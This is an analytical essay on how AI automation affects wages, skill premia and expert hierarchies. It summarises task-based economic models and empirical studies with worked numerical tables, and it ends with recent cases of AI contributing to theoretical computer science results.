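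Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat production as a sequence of necessary steps, several of which AI can carry out in a row. A firm may give AI a step that a person does better because it belongs to a longer run that AI handles. Consistent with this, AI is more likely to do a step in the data they examine when it also does the steps next to it. The same pattern could arise if neighbouring steps resemble each other.

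Handing work back and forth between people and AI is itself a burden. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* quotes a senior manager who decided against splitting routine tasks from the rest because it would need "frequent switches between the AI and human modes".

Bundling can end an able worker's return to a skill early. A worker who is still better than AI at a step may lose it, along with any premium for doing it well, because the steps on either side have been automated.

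### Pay, and the point at which the last task goes

Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because this raises the value of the tasks that people still do. They therefore think that exposure measures, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

The most a worker can be paid depends on what the firm could produce without them. The table shows this for a job with three tasks, using the formulas above and assuming free machines and a constant product price. The ordinary worker starts with a quality of 1 in each task, and the abler worker is 20 per cent better at all three. The amount a worker adds is output with that worker minus output from machines alone. If the firm's only alternative were full automation, this is the most it would pay to keep them.

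| Machine quality | Tasks the ordinary worker still does | Output with the ordinary worker | Output from machines alone | Ordinary worker adds | Abler worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 5.4 |

As the machines improve, output rises throughout, but the ordinary worker's contribution quadruples and then falls to zero. It starts to fall when the machines are twice as good as the worker originally was. The worker remains useful well after the machines pass the worker's original quality because, with only one task left, the worker can spend the whole day on it and reach a quality of 3. The worker becomes redundant only when the machines also reach 3.

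Gans makes the same point in words. Better automation can raise the value of the people a firm keeps, but once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict because the firm's alternative to employing them also improves.

The last two columns, which measure what each worker adds, extend the earlier result about ratios. The ratio of the abler worker's contribution to the other's falls from 1.7 to 1.3 as machines take over the first two tasks, then rises to 1.6 and 2.2 as the machines improve. At a machine quality of 3, only the abler worker is worth employing, because of a 20 per cent lead in the last task. This is again a deduction, and it leaves out competition from other workers, which would hold pay below these amounts.

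### Jobs with few tasks

The economist Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the number of tasks in a job is one of the most neglected influences on who loses work to AI. If a machine takes over one task in a twenty-task job, the firm still needs someone for the other nineteen. The firm no longer needs a worker once machines can do all of a job's tasks well, whether the job has three tasks or only one.

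*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that machines can do a whole job. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and the job has τ core tasks scattered at random among them, the probability is β^τ. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, they can do 90 per cent of one-task jobs, 48 per cent of seven-task jobs and 12 per cent of twenty-task jobs. When they can do 99 per cent of tasks, they can do 82 per cent of twenty-task jobs, so jobs with many tasks are safe for a long time and then disappear quickly. The formula understates the risk to these jobs because real tasks are not scattered at random, and an AI system that can do one part of a job can often do similar parts.

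Imas contrasts long-haul truck drivers with management consultants. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and on long routes the job is mostly driving, since other people load the truck and plan the logistics. A consultant does research, data analysis, presentations, client meetings and other tasks, so if AI writes the first draft of the analysis, the consultant has more time for clients. Standard measures rate the consultant as more exposed to AI, but the driver may have more to fear from it.

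Radiology is a similar case. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products and that radiologists are in higher demand than before. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, explain the results and sign the reports. But an ageing population explains part of the higher demand, so the demand does not show that AI made each radiologist more valuable.

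Imas also argues that firms have a stronger incentive to automate jobs with few tasks. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. The firm saves the workers' entire wages if that was their only remaining task, but saves no wages if they still have nineteen others to do. The argument is plausible, but it does not follow from the O-ring formulas alone. With twenty tasks and a machine as good as the worker, automating one task raises output by a factor of 2.65 through the focus effect. The extra output is worth more to the firm than the wage bill, as long as wages were less than the value of output to begin with. Imas's conclusion holds when extra time improves quality only slightly, or when customers will not pay for better quality. For example, if quality rose only with the fourth root of time, automating one task in twenty would raise output by 28 per cent. A firm whose wages exceeded 28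 per cent of the value of its output would then gain more by automating a one-task job.

A reader extended the article's argument in a comment, suggesting that firms may wait to automate a large job until outside suppliers have tools for nearly all its tasks, then automate the rest at once. Workers would have little warning.

### Where the freed time goes

All of these results assume that the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and divides it to maximise output. In the ten-task job with five tasks automated and machines that match the worker's old quality, output then rises from 1 to 32. If the worker takes all the freed time as leisure instead, output stays at 1. If the worker takes half of it as leisure and splits the rest evenly across the remaining tasks, output rises to 7.6. If the worker spends all of it on one task, output rises only to 6, because the other four tasks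 are done no better than before.

Workers enjoy some tasks more than others, and employers have limited control over how much time they spend on each. In Gans (2026), *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, an employer who pays by the hour can require a minimum amount of time on each task but cannot stop workers from spending extra time on the tasks they like. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI for documentation, support tickets and routine debugging, then spends the saved hours refining a tool they enjoy building. The employer's payroll may stay the same while the mix of work changes.

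This gives the firm another reason to automate. It may automate an enjoyable task, even one the worker does well, to keep the worker from spending too much time on it. In Gans's model, the problem disappears if the firm pays a salary for the whole bundle of tasks instead of an hourly wage. The model also implies that data on paid hours and wages, which most studies of AI and employment rely on, cannot show whether the focus effect is occurring.

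For capable workers, the effect of automation on output depends on which tasks they enjoy. People often like the tasks they are good at, and if those tasks also limit output, spending the freed time on them helps. If other tasks limit output, the freed time adds little, however talented the worker is.

### When tasks support one another

The model treats skill in each task as independent of what else the worker does. But a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image, as Silicon Continent points out. If a machine took over the conversation, the radiologist would have more time for the scan but would know less about the patient when reading it.

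Under these formulas, when the machine matches the worker's old quality, the focus effect is cancelled if the worker's skill in the remaining tasks falls by the same proportion as the share of tasks automated. Automating one task in ten gives the worker 11 per cent more time for each of the others, so a 10 per cent loss of skill in those tasks cancels the gain. With five of the ten tasks automated, skill would have to fall by half.

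Lost connections between tasks are most likely to offset the gains from automation when only a few tasks are automated. This fits the finding in *Workflows and Automation* that the first few automated tasks add little. Workers who understand the whole job also have the most to lose when automation takes over the tasks that gave them that understanding.

### Time spent supervising AI

Current AI tools do take some of the worker's time, since someone has to instruct them and check the results. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) model this in *The Directions of Technical Change*, where using AI resembles working with an assistant. A worker who spends a fraction λ of the day supervising AI has 1 − λ left for everything else. The AI's capability is defined as the amount of work it produces per hour of supervision, so a better tool needs less supervision for the same result.

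Their model does not multiply qualities as the O-ring model does, but replacing h with (1 − λ)h makes the same deduction in Gans and Goldfarb's formula. With five of ten tasks automated, output rises 10.5-fold instead of 32-fold if supervision takes 20 per cent of the day. If supervision takes half the day, it uses up all the time the machines saved, and output is no higher than before automation.

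Supervision may also become a skill in which people differ. Suppose two workers are equally good at the five remaining tasks, but one needs 10 per cent of the day to supervise the machines and the other needs 30 per cent. The faster supervisor produces 3.5 times as much. This gap is larger than a 20 per cent advantage in every remaining task would create, and it comes from an ability that was worth nothing before AI.

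Koren and colleagues also show that a tool can be better than the worker at something and still not be worth using. It has to produce more per hour of supervision than the worker could produce alone, and it has to help with work the job needs more of. A programmer whose projects are held up by careful code review gains little from a tool that writes code faster. The value of a tool depends on both the worker's skills and the job's requirements, so two people with the same job title can be right to make different choices about using it.

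In their model, a tool becomes worth using for part of the day at one level of capability and worth supervising all day only at a higher level. Between the two levels, the worker does the rest of the work by hand. Near the lower threshold, a small improvement in capability greatly widens the range of tools worth adopting. The worker makes this choice without buying expensive equipment, since using the tool mainly takes their own attention, so AI use can spread through a firm before its managers have decided anything about it.

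## Automating commoditised tasks

The focus effect helps workers who keep part of their job. People whose only task was automated have nothing left to focus on. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task-based model, their pay depends on how many tasks remain for people with the same skills and on how much demand there is for those tasks.

### The task model, step by step

*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) describes an economy whose output requires many different tasks. Making and selling a smartphone, for example, involves design, assembly, quality control, advertising and transport. The tasks are complements, so better advertising cannot make up for a missing battery. But within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so whichever can do the task at lower cost does all of it.

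Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and completes three units of a task in that time, so each unit costs $10 in labour. A machine that costs $12 a unit has no effect, but one that costs $9 takes over the whole task, and the price of the task falls to $9 a unit.

This has opposite effects on wages. The workers who did the task now crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of what each of them adds. This loss is displacement. But the lower cost also raises output, and with it the demand for every task that people still do. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the productivity effect. If each group of workers can do only its own tasks, the net result for a group is:

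wage after ÷ wage before = (output after ÷ output before × share of its tasks the group keeps)^(1/λ)

λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The lower λ is, the more the value of the remaining tasks falls when displaced workers crowd into them.

The table applies the model to a group that earns a quarter of all wages and loses a tenth of its tasks, with λ set to 0.5 and capital's initial share of output set to a fifth.

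| Machine's cost compared with labour | Output | Displaced group's wage | Other workers' wage | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% lower | +2.6% | −15% | +5% | +0.2% |
| 50% lower | +3.1% | −14% | +6% | +1.3% |
| Free | +5.0% | −11% | +10% | +5.0% |

The displaced group loses even if the machine is free, because output would have to rise by 11 per cent to make up for the loss of a tenth of its tasks. Everyone else gains. The cost of the machine makes little difference to the displaced group but a large difference to the average. A machine displaces workers if it is at all cheaper than they are, but the gain in output depends on how much cheaper it is. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when the machines are barely better than the people they replace, so that they displace workers but add almost nothing to output.

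A group's real wage can therefore rise only if enough extra output comes from elsewhere. For example, it could come from automating other groups' tasks, or from improving the machines in tasks that are already automated, which displaces no one. The average wage always rises in this model, but that result depends on competitive markets, constant returns to scale and a supply of capital that expands without becoming more expensive.

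New tasks can also raise a group's wage by giving its members more kinds of work to spread across. Radiology, for example, became a major occupation because of advances in imaging technology. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, new work pays a premium because the expertise it needs is scarce. But new work may not help the people whom automation displaced. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* points out that the workers who benefit from new expertise are usually not those whose old expertise has become obsolete.

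Acemoglu and colleagues tested the model on 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as age, gender and race, between 1980 and 2016. Where automation took 10 per cent of a group's tasks, its wage fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per adult fell by 8.2 per cent. Where a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67 to 84 per cent of the changes in wages between groups. These comparisons leave out any productivity gain that all groups shared, so a group whose relative wage fell by 12 per cent may have lost less in real terms, or nothing.

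### How a skill loses its price

When a task becomes commoditised, competition pushes its price down to the cost of the cheapest way of doing it.

Suppose someone transcribes recorded interviews for a living, charging $40 a recording and completing eight a day. That brings in $320 a day. A faster transcriber completes sixteen and earns $640. Either of them could earn $160 a day in other work, where their speed at transcription is of no use. Several companies then start to sell transcription software that is just as accurate:

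- When the software costs $15 a recording, the price falls to $15. The ordinary transcriber would now make $120 a day, so they change jobs. The faster one makes $240 and stays.
- When the software costs $5, the faster transcriber would make only $80 and leaves too.

The faster transcriber's advantage falls from $320 a day to $80 and then to zero. They are still twice as fast, but nobody will pay for the speed. This is the full case against the idea that AI rewards ability. The best specialists stay in work a little longer than the others, but a skill with no other use is worth no more than it costs to have a machine do the task.

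The price may not fall all the way if a single company owns the software, because that company could charge almost as much as the cheapest human transcriber and keep most of the saving. The transcribers would still lose their work, but their customers would gain less. The price also stays higher if a person has to check the result. If checking takes fifteen minutes at $20 an hour, a recording costs $10 rather than $5. The checker earns a premium only if few people can do the checking.

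*Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) shows that automation always lowers the real wage of people whose strengths and weaknesses across tasks closely match the machine's, as the transcribers' do, while others can gain. Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the study of automation, argued in 1950 that workers who compete with machines would suffer as if they were competing with slave labour, but the paper finds that this is true only for some workers.

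### Which tasks disappear, as well as how many

The transcribers' job had only one task. When a job has several and some are automated, its pay can rise or fall depending on which ones. Autor and Thompson (2025) explain this in *Expertise* with a model in which each task requires a certain level of expertise. Workers can do any task up to their own level, but none above it. They must be able to do every task in their job that machines do not do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the job.

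Suppose 1,000 people can do the hardest task in a job and 10,000 can do the next hardest. If software takes over the easy tasks, the job is still open to only 1,000 people. Each of them now spends more time on work that few others can do, and pay rises. If software takes over the hardest task, the job is open to 10,000 people. More of them enter, pay falls, and the original 1,000 lose the whole value of their scarce skill.

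To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018, along with pay and employment in 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each description were. "Color", for example, appears almost a thousand times as often in ordinary texts as "luminance". They then used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to match the old and new descriptions and find which tasks had disappeared. File clerks, for instance, had stopped operating a keypunch and started entering data into computer systems.

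Occupations that required more expertise paid more. A difference of one standard deviation went with pay about 18 per cent higher in 1980 and 36 per cent higher in 2018. After adjusting for education and broad type of occupation, the differences were 7 and 13 per cent. Changes within an occupation had the effects that the model predicts:

- A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in expertise went with pay about 1.8 per cent higher and employment 5.1 per cent lower.
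- A 10 per cent rise in the number of tasks went with pay 3.3 per cent higher and employment 14 per cent higher.

Pay and employment therefore moved together when the number of tasks changed, but in opposite directions when the required expertise changed. Most changes in expertise were small. The average rise was less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade.

These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also looked at the effect of computers on routine tasks. Half of the tasks listed in 1977 were routine, as were two-thirds of those that had disappeared by 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would change if every routine task disappeared. About half of occupations would lose expertise and the rest would gain it. Relative pay later fell in the first group and rose in the second. The matching result for employment was clear only after they left out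 four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators and some machine operators. Their model assumes that every job keeps some tasks for people, so it cannot describe an occupation that machines take over almost completely. The task model and the transcription example fit those occupations better.

### Two kinds of clerk

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and were left with problems that required specialised knowledge. The work inventory clerks lost included the calculations and record-keeping that had required the most training, so they were left mainly with counting and stocking.

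| | Accounting clerks, 1980 | Accounting clerks, 2018 | Inventory clerks, 1980 | Inventory clerks, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' hourly pay rose by 39 per cent, while the number of jobs fell by 32 per cent. Multiplying hourly pay by the number of jobs gives a rough total of $21 million an hour for the whole occupation in 1980 and $20 million in 2018, so total pay fell only slightly.

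Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk became more productive and firms did not need much more accounting. Their own explanation assumes that demand grows enough to absorb the extra output. Average pay could also have risen partly because the least expert clerks left, even if the others earned no more. In the data, both the mix of workers and the pay of those who stayed appear to have changed, but the estimates are too imprecise to separate the two effects.

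The measure of expertise is also weakest for managers. Descriptions of their work are often vague ("improve efficiency"), so managers score low, and those with higher scores tended to be paid less. The study therefore provides little evidence about the returns to ability in management, where many highly paid people work.

The clerks' experience seems to conflict with the finding of Acemoglu and colleagues that groups lose relative pay when they lose tasks to automation, partly because the studies follow different people. An occupation's average pay covers only those who hold the job in a given year, so it leaves out an accounting clerk who lost the job in 1995 and went to work in a shop. The average for that person's demographic group still includes them. Average pay in an occupation can therefore rise while people who used to work in it suffer large losses.

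### Why machines often start in the middle

Autor and Thompson assume that machines can do certain tasks. Acemoglu and Loebbing explain which tasks are worth automating. They rank tasks by complexity and workers by skill, and assume that the advantage of more skilled workers grows with task complexity. Machines can then be cheapest for tasks of medium complexity, because low-wage workers do the simplest tasks and the most complex ones are hard for machines.

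For example, suppose a simple task costs $8 if a person does it and $10 if a machine does. A moderately complex task costs $20 with a person and $12 with a machine, and a complex one costs $60 with a person and $120 with a machine. Machines then do only the moderately complex task. If machines become 40 per cent cheaper, their costs for the three tasks fall to $6, about $7 and $72, and they take over the simple task as well. A higher minimum wage could have the same effect by raising the cost of having a person do the simple task.

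Automating tasks of middling complexity lowers the *skill premium*, the extra pay that a more skilled worker earns over a less skilled one, below those tasks and raises it above them. Workers who used to do the automated tasks, and others with similar skills, lose most relative to everyone else because they have to compete for simpler or more complex work. Suppose three workers with low, middling and high skill earn $15, $25 and $50 an hour, and after automation they earn $16, $24 and $55. The middling worker's premium over the least skilled one falls from 67 to 50 per cent, while the most skilled worker's premium over the middling one rises from 100 to 129 per cent. A study of only the bottom half would therefore find that automation narrows pay gaps, even though it widens them in the top half.

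In the model, real wages are most likely to fall at the start, when machines do few tasks and the gains in output are small. Later, cheaper machines raise output by more, but they may also take over the simplest tasks. If they do, the skill premium rises at every level from then on, and the least skilled workers do worst.

Acemoglu and Loebbing chose their model's parameters to match American wages in 1980 and estimates of how automation changed them up to 2016. With these parameters, machines are relatively better at simpler tasks. Their theory also allows machines to be relatively better at complex tasks, in which case automation would eventually take over all tasks above a certain level of complexity. We cannot tell from computer-era data which case applies to AI.

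### Routine tasks and commoditised tasks

Economists often describe the tasks that computers took over as routine, meaning that people can write down the rules for doing them. A commoditised task is one that many others can supply. It need not be routine, and a routine task need not be commoditised.

| | Few people can do it | Many suppliers can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Follows explicit rules | Price calculations that inventory clerks once did | Copying figures from a form |
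| Has no explicit rules | Diagnosing an unusual illness | Greeting customers |

Greeting customers is hard to automate and pays little. Autor and Thompson point out that such tasks require sophisticated abilities, but almost every adult has those abilities. The inventory clerks' calculations, by contrast, were easy to program, yet they supported the clerks' pay until software could do them.

Older software could take over only tasks whose rules a programmer could state. AI systems learn from examples, so they can also do work that people know how to do but cannot fully explain, such as recognising a face or making a persuasive argument. Scarce non-routine skills can therefore become commoditised. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) classifies tasks by how much knowledge, clarity of goal, interdependence and context they involve, which helps to show where this is likely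 to happen. Buyers can easily compare suppliers of a self-contained task with a clear goal, such as translating a leaflet, and demand for writing and translation has already fallen in online markets. Comparing suppliers is harder when the work depends on knowing a particular client or project.

Automation can also commoditise a task that it leaves to people. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, who once needed detailed knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation took over route-finding but left the driving to people. Many more people could then work as taxi drivers, and pay fell. Drivers who had spent years learning the streets lost their advantage.

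How automating a task affects a worker depends on what else that worker does. Suppose a professor spends five hours a week proofreading and an editorial assistant spends thirty. AI that proofreads well gives the professor five more hours for research, and it removes a weak link if slow proofreading was delaying the professor's publications. It also does most of the assistant's work and replaces the skill that justified the assistant's salary. Similarly, basic coding is easy for a senior software engineer but a large part of what a junior developer has to offer.

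### What people use AI for

The best public evidence on which tasks AI takes over comes from AI companies' own records. Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported in January 2026 that people tended to give Claude tasks that required more education than tasks in the wider economy. After adjusting for how often Claude succeeded and how important each task was to the job, Anthropic found that Claude could do large parts of the work of both data entry keyers and database architects. Data entry is routine and many people can do it, while designing a database takes specialised knowledge, so AI can do more than work that was already commoditised.

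Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers a week in February. Coding was still the most common use, at 35 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The ten most common tasks made up 19 per cent of use on the Claude website and app, down from 24 per cent three months earlier, so use was spreading across more kinds of work. In about half of all jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, a share Anthropic found had barely changed since November.

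AI use is closer to the task model when the software takes over a task than when it helps a person do it. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, users worked with Claude instead of handing the task over in 53 per cent of conversations on the website and app. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate far more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of their use as automation, and they used Claude more heavily for coding and office work. The automated share later fell sharply, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified.

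These figures come from one company's users, and models have become much more capable since February. They also do not show whether anyone lost work, because a person may use AI for something they would otherwise have done themselves or not done at all.

The education a task requires also doesn't show whether automating it would raise or lower pay. Autor and Thompson's result depends on how much expertise a task takes compared with the rest of the same job, not with the economy as a whole. Writing a database query takes more education than most work, but it may be among the easier things a database architect does. If AI takes over the queries and leaves the design decisions, the architect's pay could rise. If it takes over the design decisions too, more people could do what remains, and pay could fall. Data entry keyers have few harder tasks to fall back on, so they are likely to lose their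 jobs if data entry gets cheaper.

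## AI as subordinate, adviser or rival of experts

Firms divide work by difficulty as well as by task. Less knowledgeable workers handle the common problems and leave the rest to experts. An expert's gain from AI therefore depends on whether the AI works under the expert, advises the people who used to ask the expert for help, or solves problems that the expert cannot.

### How a hierarchy multiplies an expert's time

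*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains hierarchies by the cost of finding someone who knows the answer to a problem. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the exceptions to specialised solvers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) quotes Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors and described his own role this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

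The solver's time is the scarce input. Suppose each worker takes on one case at a time and can solve a share z of cases alone. Each question to the solver uses up h of the solver's time, measured against the time a case takes the worker, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The number of workers that one solver can support is then:

n = 1/(h × (1 − z))

For example, if a junior engineer handles one case a week and each question takes a senior engineer four hours of a 40-hour week, h is 0.1 and the senior can answer ten questions a week.

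| Share of cases juniors solve alone | Cases one senior can cover a week | Extra cases solved if the senior knows 95% of all answers instead of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1 |
| 80% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 5 |

If software raises the share of cases that juniors solve from 50 to 90 per cent, the better senior's lead grows fivefold, even though neither senior has become more skilled. In a 2025 lecture, *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano connected this to Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars. In that theory, a few people can earn enormous amounts when many mediocre performances cannot replace an excellent one and when technology lets one person serve a large market cheaply. Garicano thinks AI meets the second condition for work that depends on judgement.

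Experts can also become redundant by the same arithmetic. A firm with 1,000 cases a week needs 50 seniors when juniors solve half of them, but only 10 when juniors solve 90 per cent. The ten best seniors could each be worth more, while the other forty lose their positions unless cheaper service brings in many more cases.

In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) reviewed early empirical studies of such organisations and concluded that the evidence so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications. Both men helped build the theory, and the studies predate AI that could do knowledge work.

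### Autonomous AI as a worker and as a solver

Ide and Talamàs add AI to this hierarchy. Each person has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, and someone at 0.8 can solve 80 per cent of problems alone. A solved problem is worth 1. AI agents all have the same knowledge because firms can rent computing power and would use it to run the best model available. Autonomous agents can solve problems themselves or answer questions, just as people can. There are more agents than people can work with, so some always work alone, and the rent for an agent equals what it produces alone. An agent with a knowledge level of 0.425 therefore costs 0.425.

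The table applies Ide and Talamàs's wage formulas to the example in their diagrams, where knowledge is spread evenly across people and h is one half. Before AI, people with knowledge above 0.76 are solvers. They call an AI *basic* if its knowledge matches that of someone who was a worker before AI, and *advanced* if it matches that of someone who was a solver.

| | No AI | Autonomous, basic (0.425) | Autonomous, advanced (0.85) | Adviser only, basic (0.425) | Adviser only, advanced (0.85) |
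|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at knowledge 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Pay at knowledge 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Pay at knowledge 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.65 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| Pay at knowledge 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Output per person, with three AI agents each | 0.69 | 2.04 | 3.26 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Share of people who are solvers | 24% | 47% | 15% | 19% | 2% |

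With basic autonomous AI, the most knowledgeable person's pay rises by 27 per cent. This person used to support about 8.5 human workers, each costing 0.81, and now supports about 3.5 AI agents, each costing 0.43. The team produces less than half as much, but the margin on each case rises from 0.19 to 0.58.

The least knowledgeable person loses a quarter of their pay because they end up with a less knowledgeable solver. Before AI, their solver had a knowledge level of 0.76, so they completed 76 per cent of their cases, and the solver's time cost 0.41. The best solvers now work with AI agents, and the person's new solver has a knowledge level of only 0.53. The new solver costs 0.27, but the saving of 0.14 does not make up for the 0.23 of lost output. As anecdotal evidence of a similar change in investment banking, Ide and Talamàs cite a 2024 study by Beane and Anthony, which found that AI had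 distanced junior analysts from senior partners.

Advanced autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people because they can afford to use it as their solver. Someone who can solve nothing alone completes 85 per cent of their cases with its help, pays 0.43 for the agent's time and keeps 0.43. The most knowledgeable people still gain, because they can support agents that rarely need help.

People whose knowledge is close to the AI's lose, since an agent is a perfect substitute for them. Someone at exactly the AI's level always loses. Pay at that level falls from 0.58 to 0.43 with basic AI and from 1.00 to 0.85 with advanced AI. In this example, roughly the top 39 per cent of people gain from basic AI, while the bottom 63 per cent and the top 5 per cent gain from advanced AI. The advanced AI therefore helps more people in total but fewer experts.

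An expert who supports AI agents earns:

pay = (1/h) × (z − AI's knowledge)/(1 − AI's knowledge)

An expert's earnings equal the number of questions they have time for, multiplied by the share of the AI's failures they can solve. An expert with a knowledge level of 0.97 can solve 95 per cent of the basic AI's failures and 80 per cent of the advanced AI's, and so earns 1.90 with the basic AI and 1.60 with the advanced one. Someone who can solve everything earns 2 in both cases. As AI improves, general knowledge is worth less, and the ability to solve the particular problems that AI cannot solve is worth more.

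The most knowledgeable people are guaranteed to gain from AI only if each request for help takes little enough time and AI knows less than they do. In an earlier version of the paper, AI sometimes harmed them when h was high. They also lose if AI's knowledge level reaches 1. In this example their pay would then fall from 2.00 to 1.00, because an AI agent could do everything they can do for the same price. The drop is sudden because the model assumes that some people can solve every problem. Real experts have limits too, so their pay would start to fall before AI reached that level.

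### AI that can only advise

A non-autonomous AI can answer questions but cannot take on a case. Some of its capacity always goes unused, so its rent falls to zero. In the example with advanced AI, the bottom 73 per cent of people use it, complete 85 per cent of their cases and keep everything they produce. The return to knowledge within this group is therefore zero, and someone who can solve no problems alone earns as much as someone who can solve 70 per cent of them.

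Experts do worse, because the free adviser competes with them and cannot do their routine work. The most knowledgeable person's pay falls to 1.24, 22 per cent less than before AI. In a firm with more layers, workers could ask the AI first and pass on fewer questions, so an advanced adviser could help the expert cover more cases. Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people would still prefer an autonomous AI.

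Nobody uses a non-autonomous AI that has too little knowledge. In this example, its knowledge must exceed 0.36, the pay of the least knowledgeable person before AI. When its knowledge is 0.425, only the bottom 10 per cent use it and most people's pay hardly changes.

Output is always higher with autonomous AI, because banning AI from working independently leaves computing power idle. But most of the extra output goes to the owners of the computers. With advanced AI, output per person in the table is almost four times as high if the AI is autonomous, but average pay is lower, at 0.71 rather than 0.87. With basic AI, average pay is higher if the AI is autonomous. Ide and Talamàs conclude that limits on AI autonomy reduce output but increase equality.

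Most real tools fall between the two extremes. Their example is Harvey, a legal AI product that automates much document review and contract analysis but cannot argue a case in court. They add that the same AI can be basic in one country and advanced in another, because the knowledge a person needs to work as a solver depends on how much everyone else knows.

### Garicano's four cases

Garicano's lecture sorts the possibilities by the AI's knowledge and autonomy:

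| | AI with basic knowledge | AI with expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Top experts use AI to apply their judgement cheaply and widely, and entry-level jobs disappear | AI replaces most experts as well as workers, and firms keep a few "super-experts" |
| Non-autonomous | Novices learn what experts know and catch up, while experts gain little | Everyone can perform almost like an expert, and experience loses much of its value |

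Garicano tries to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Payroll data show young workers losing jobs in fields exposed to AI, while an experiment with customer support agents found that an AI assistant helped novices most. Garicano argues that the payroll data reflect firms that use AI to replace workers, whereas the support company chose to use it as an adviser. If so, the effect on these workers depends on how managers choose to use AI. This is a plausible reading, but the two studies also differ in their workers, occupations and time periods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of using AI as a replacement rather than an adviser.

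Garicano expects widespread unemployment if AI becomes both autonomous and expert. In Ide and Talamàs's main model, such AI leaves nobody unemployed, and both the least and the most knowledgeable people gain. The predictions differ because this model assumes that there are always more problems worth solving than people and computers can handle. When Ide and Talamàs drop that assumption in an extension, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in what AI cannot solve.

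### When AI supplies the main idea

In September 2025, Garicano judged that generative AI was still mostly in the basic category. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a similar view that month. He wrote that AI could almost certainly not write a whole research paper but could help people "get unstuck" if they otherwise knew what they were doing (quoted in Willison, 2025), which made it an adviser to experts at the time.

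Theoretical computer science moved past that stage within about a year. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and that OpenAI's proof used a completely new construction that she found bizarre.

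In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved another old problem, one that Moshkovitz had also spent about two years on. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a method for finding one whose running time grew in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The new method is as fast and makes no random choices. Khanna, Putterman and Song state that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal human intellectual intervention (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They then carefully verified the work, simplified it and made it clearer.

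People seem to have had a larger part in *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), another recent paper on spanning trees. They developed the ideas behind two main theorems in discussions with GPT-6 Astra, then checked that everything was correct and original.

In both cases people checked the final work. Both papers are specialists' own accounts of what they did, so they show how experts chose to use AI, but not whether less expert people could have done the same.

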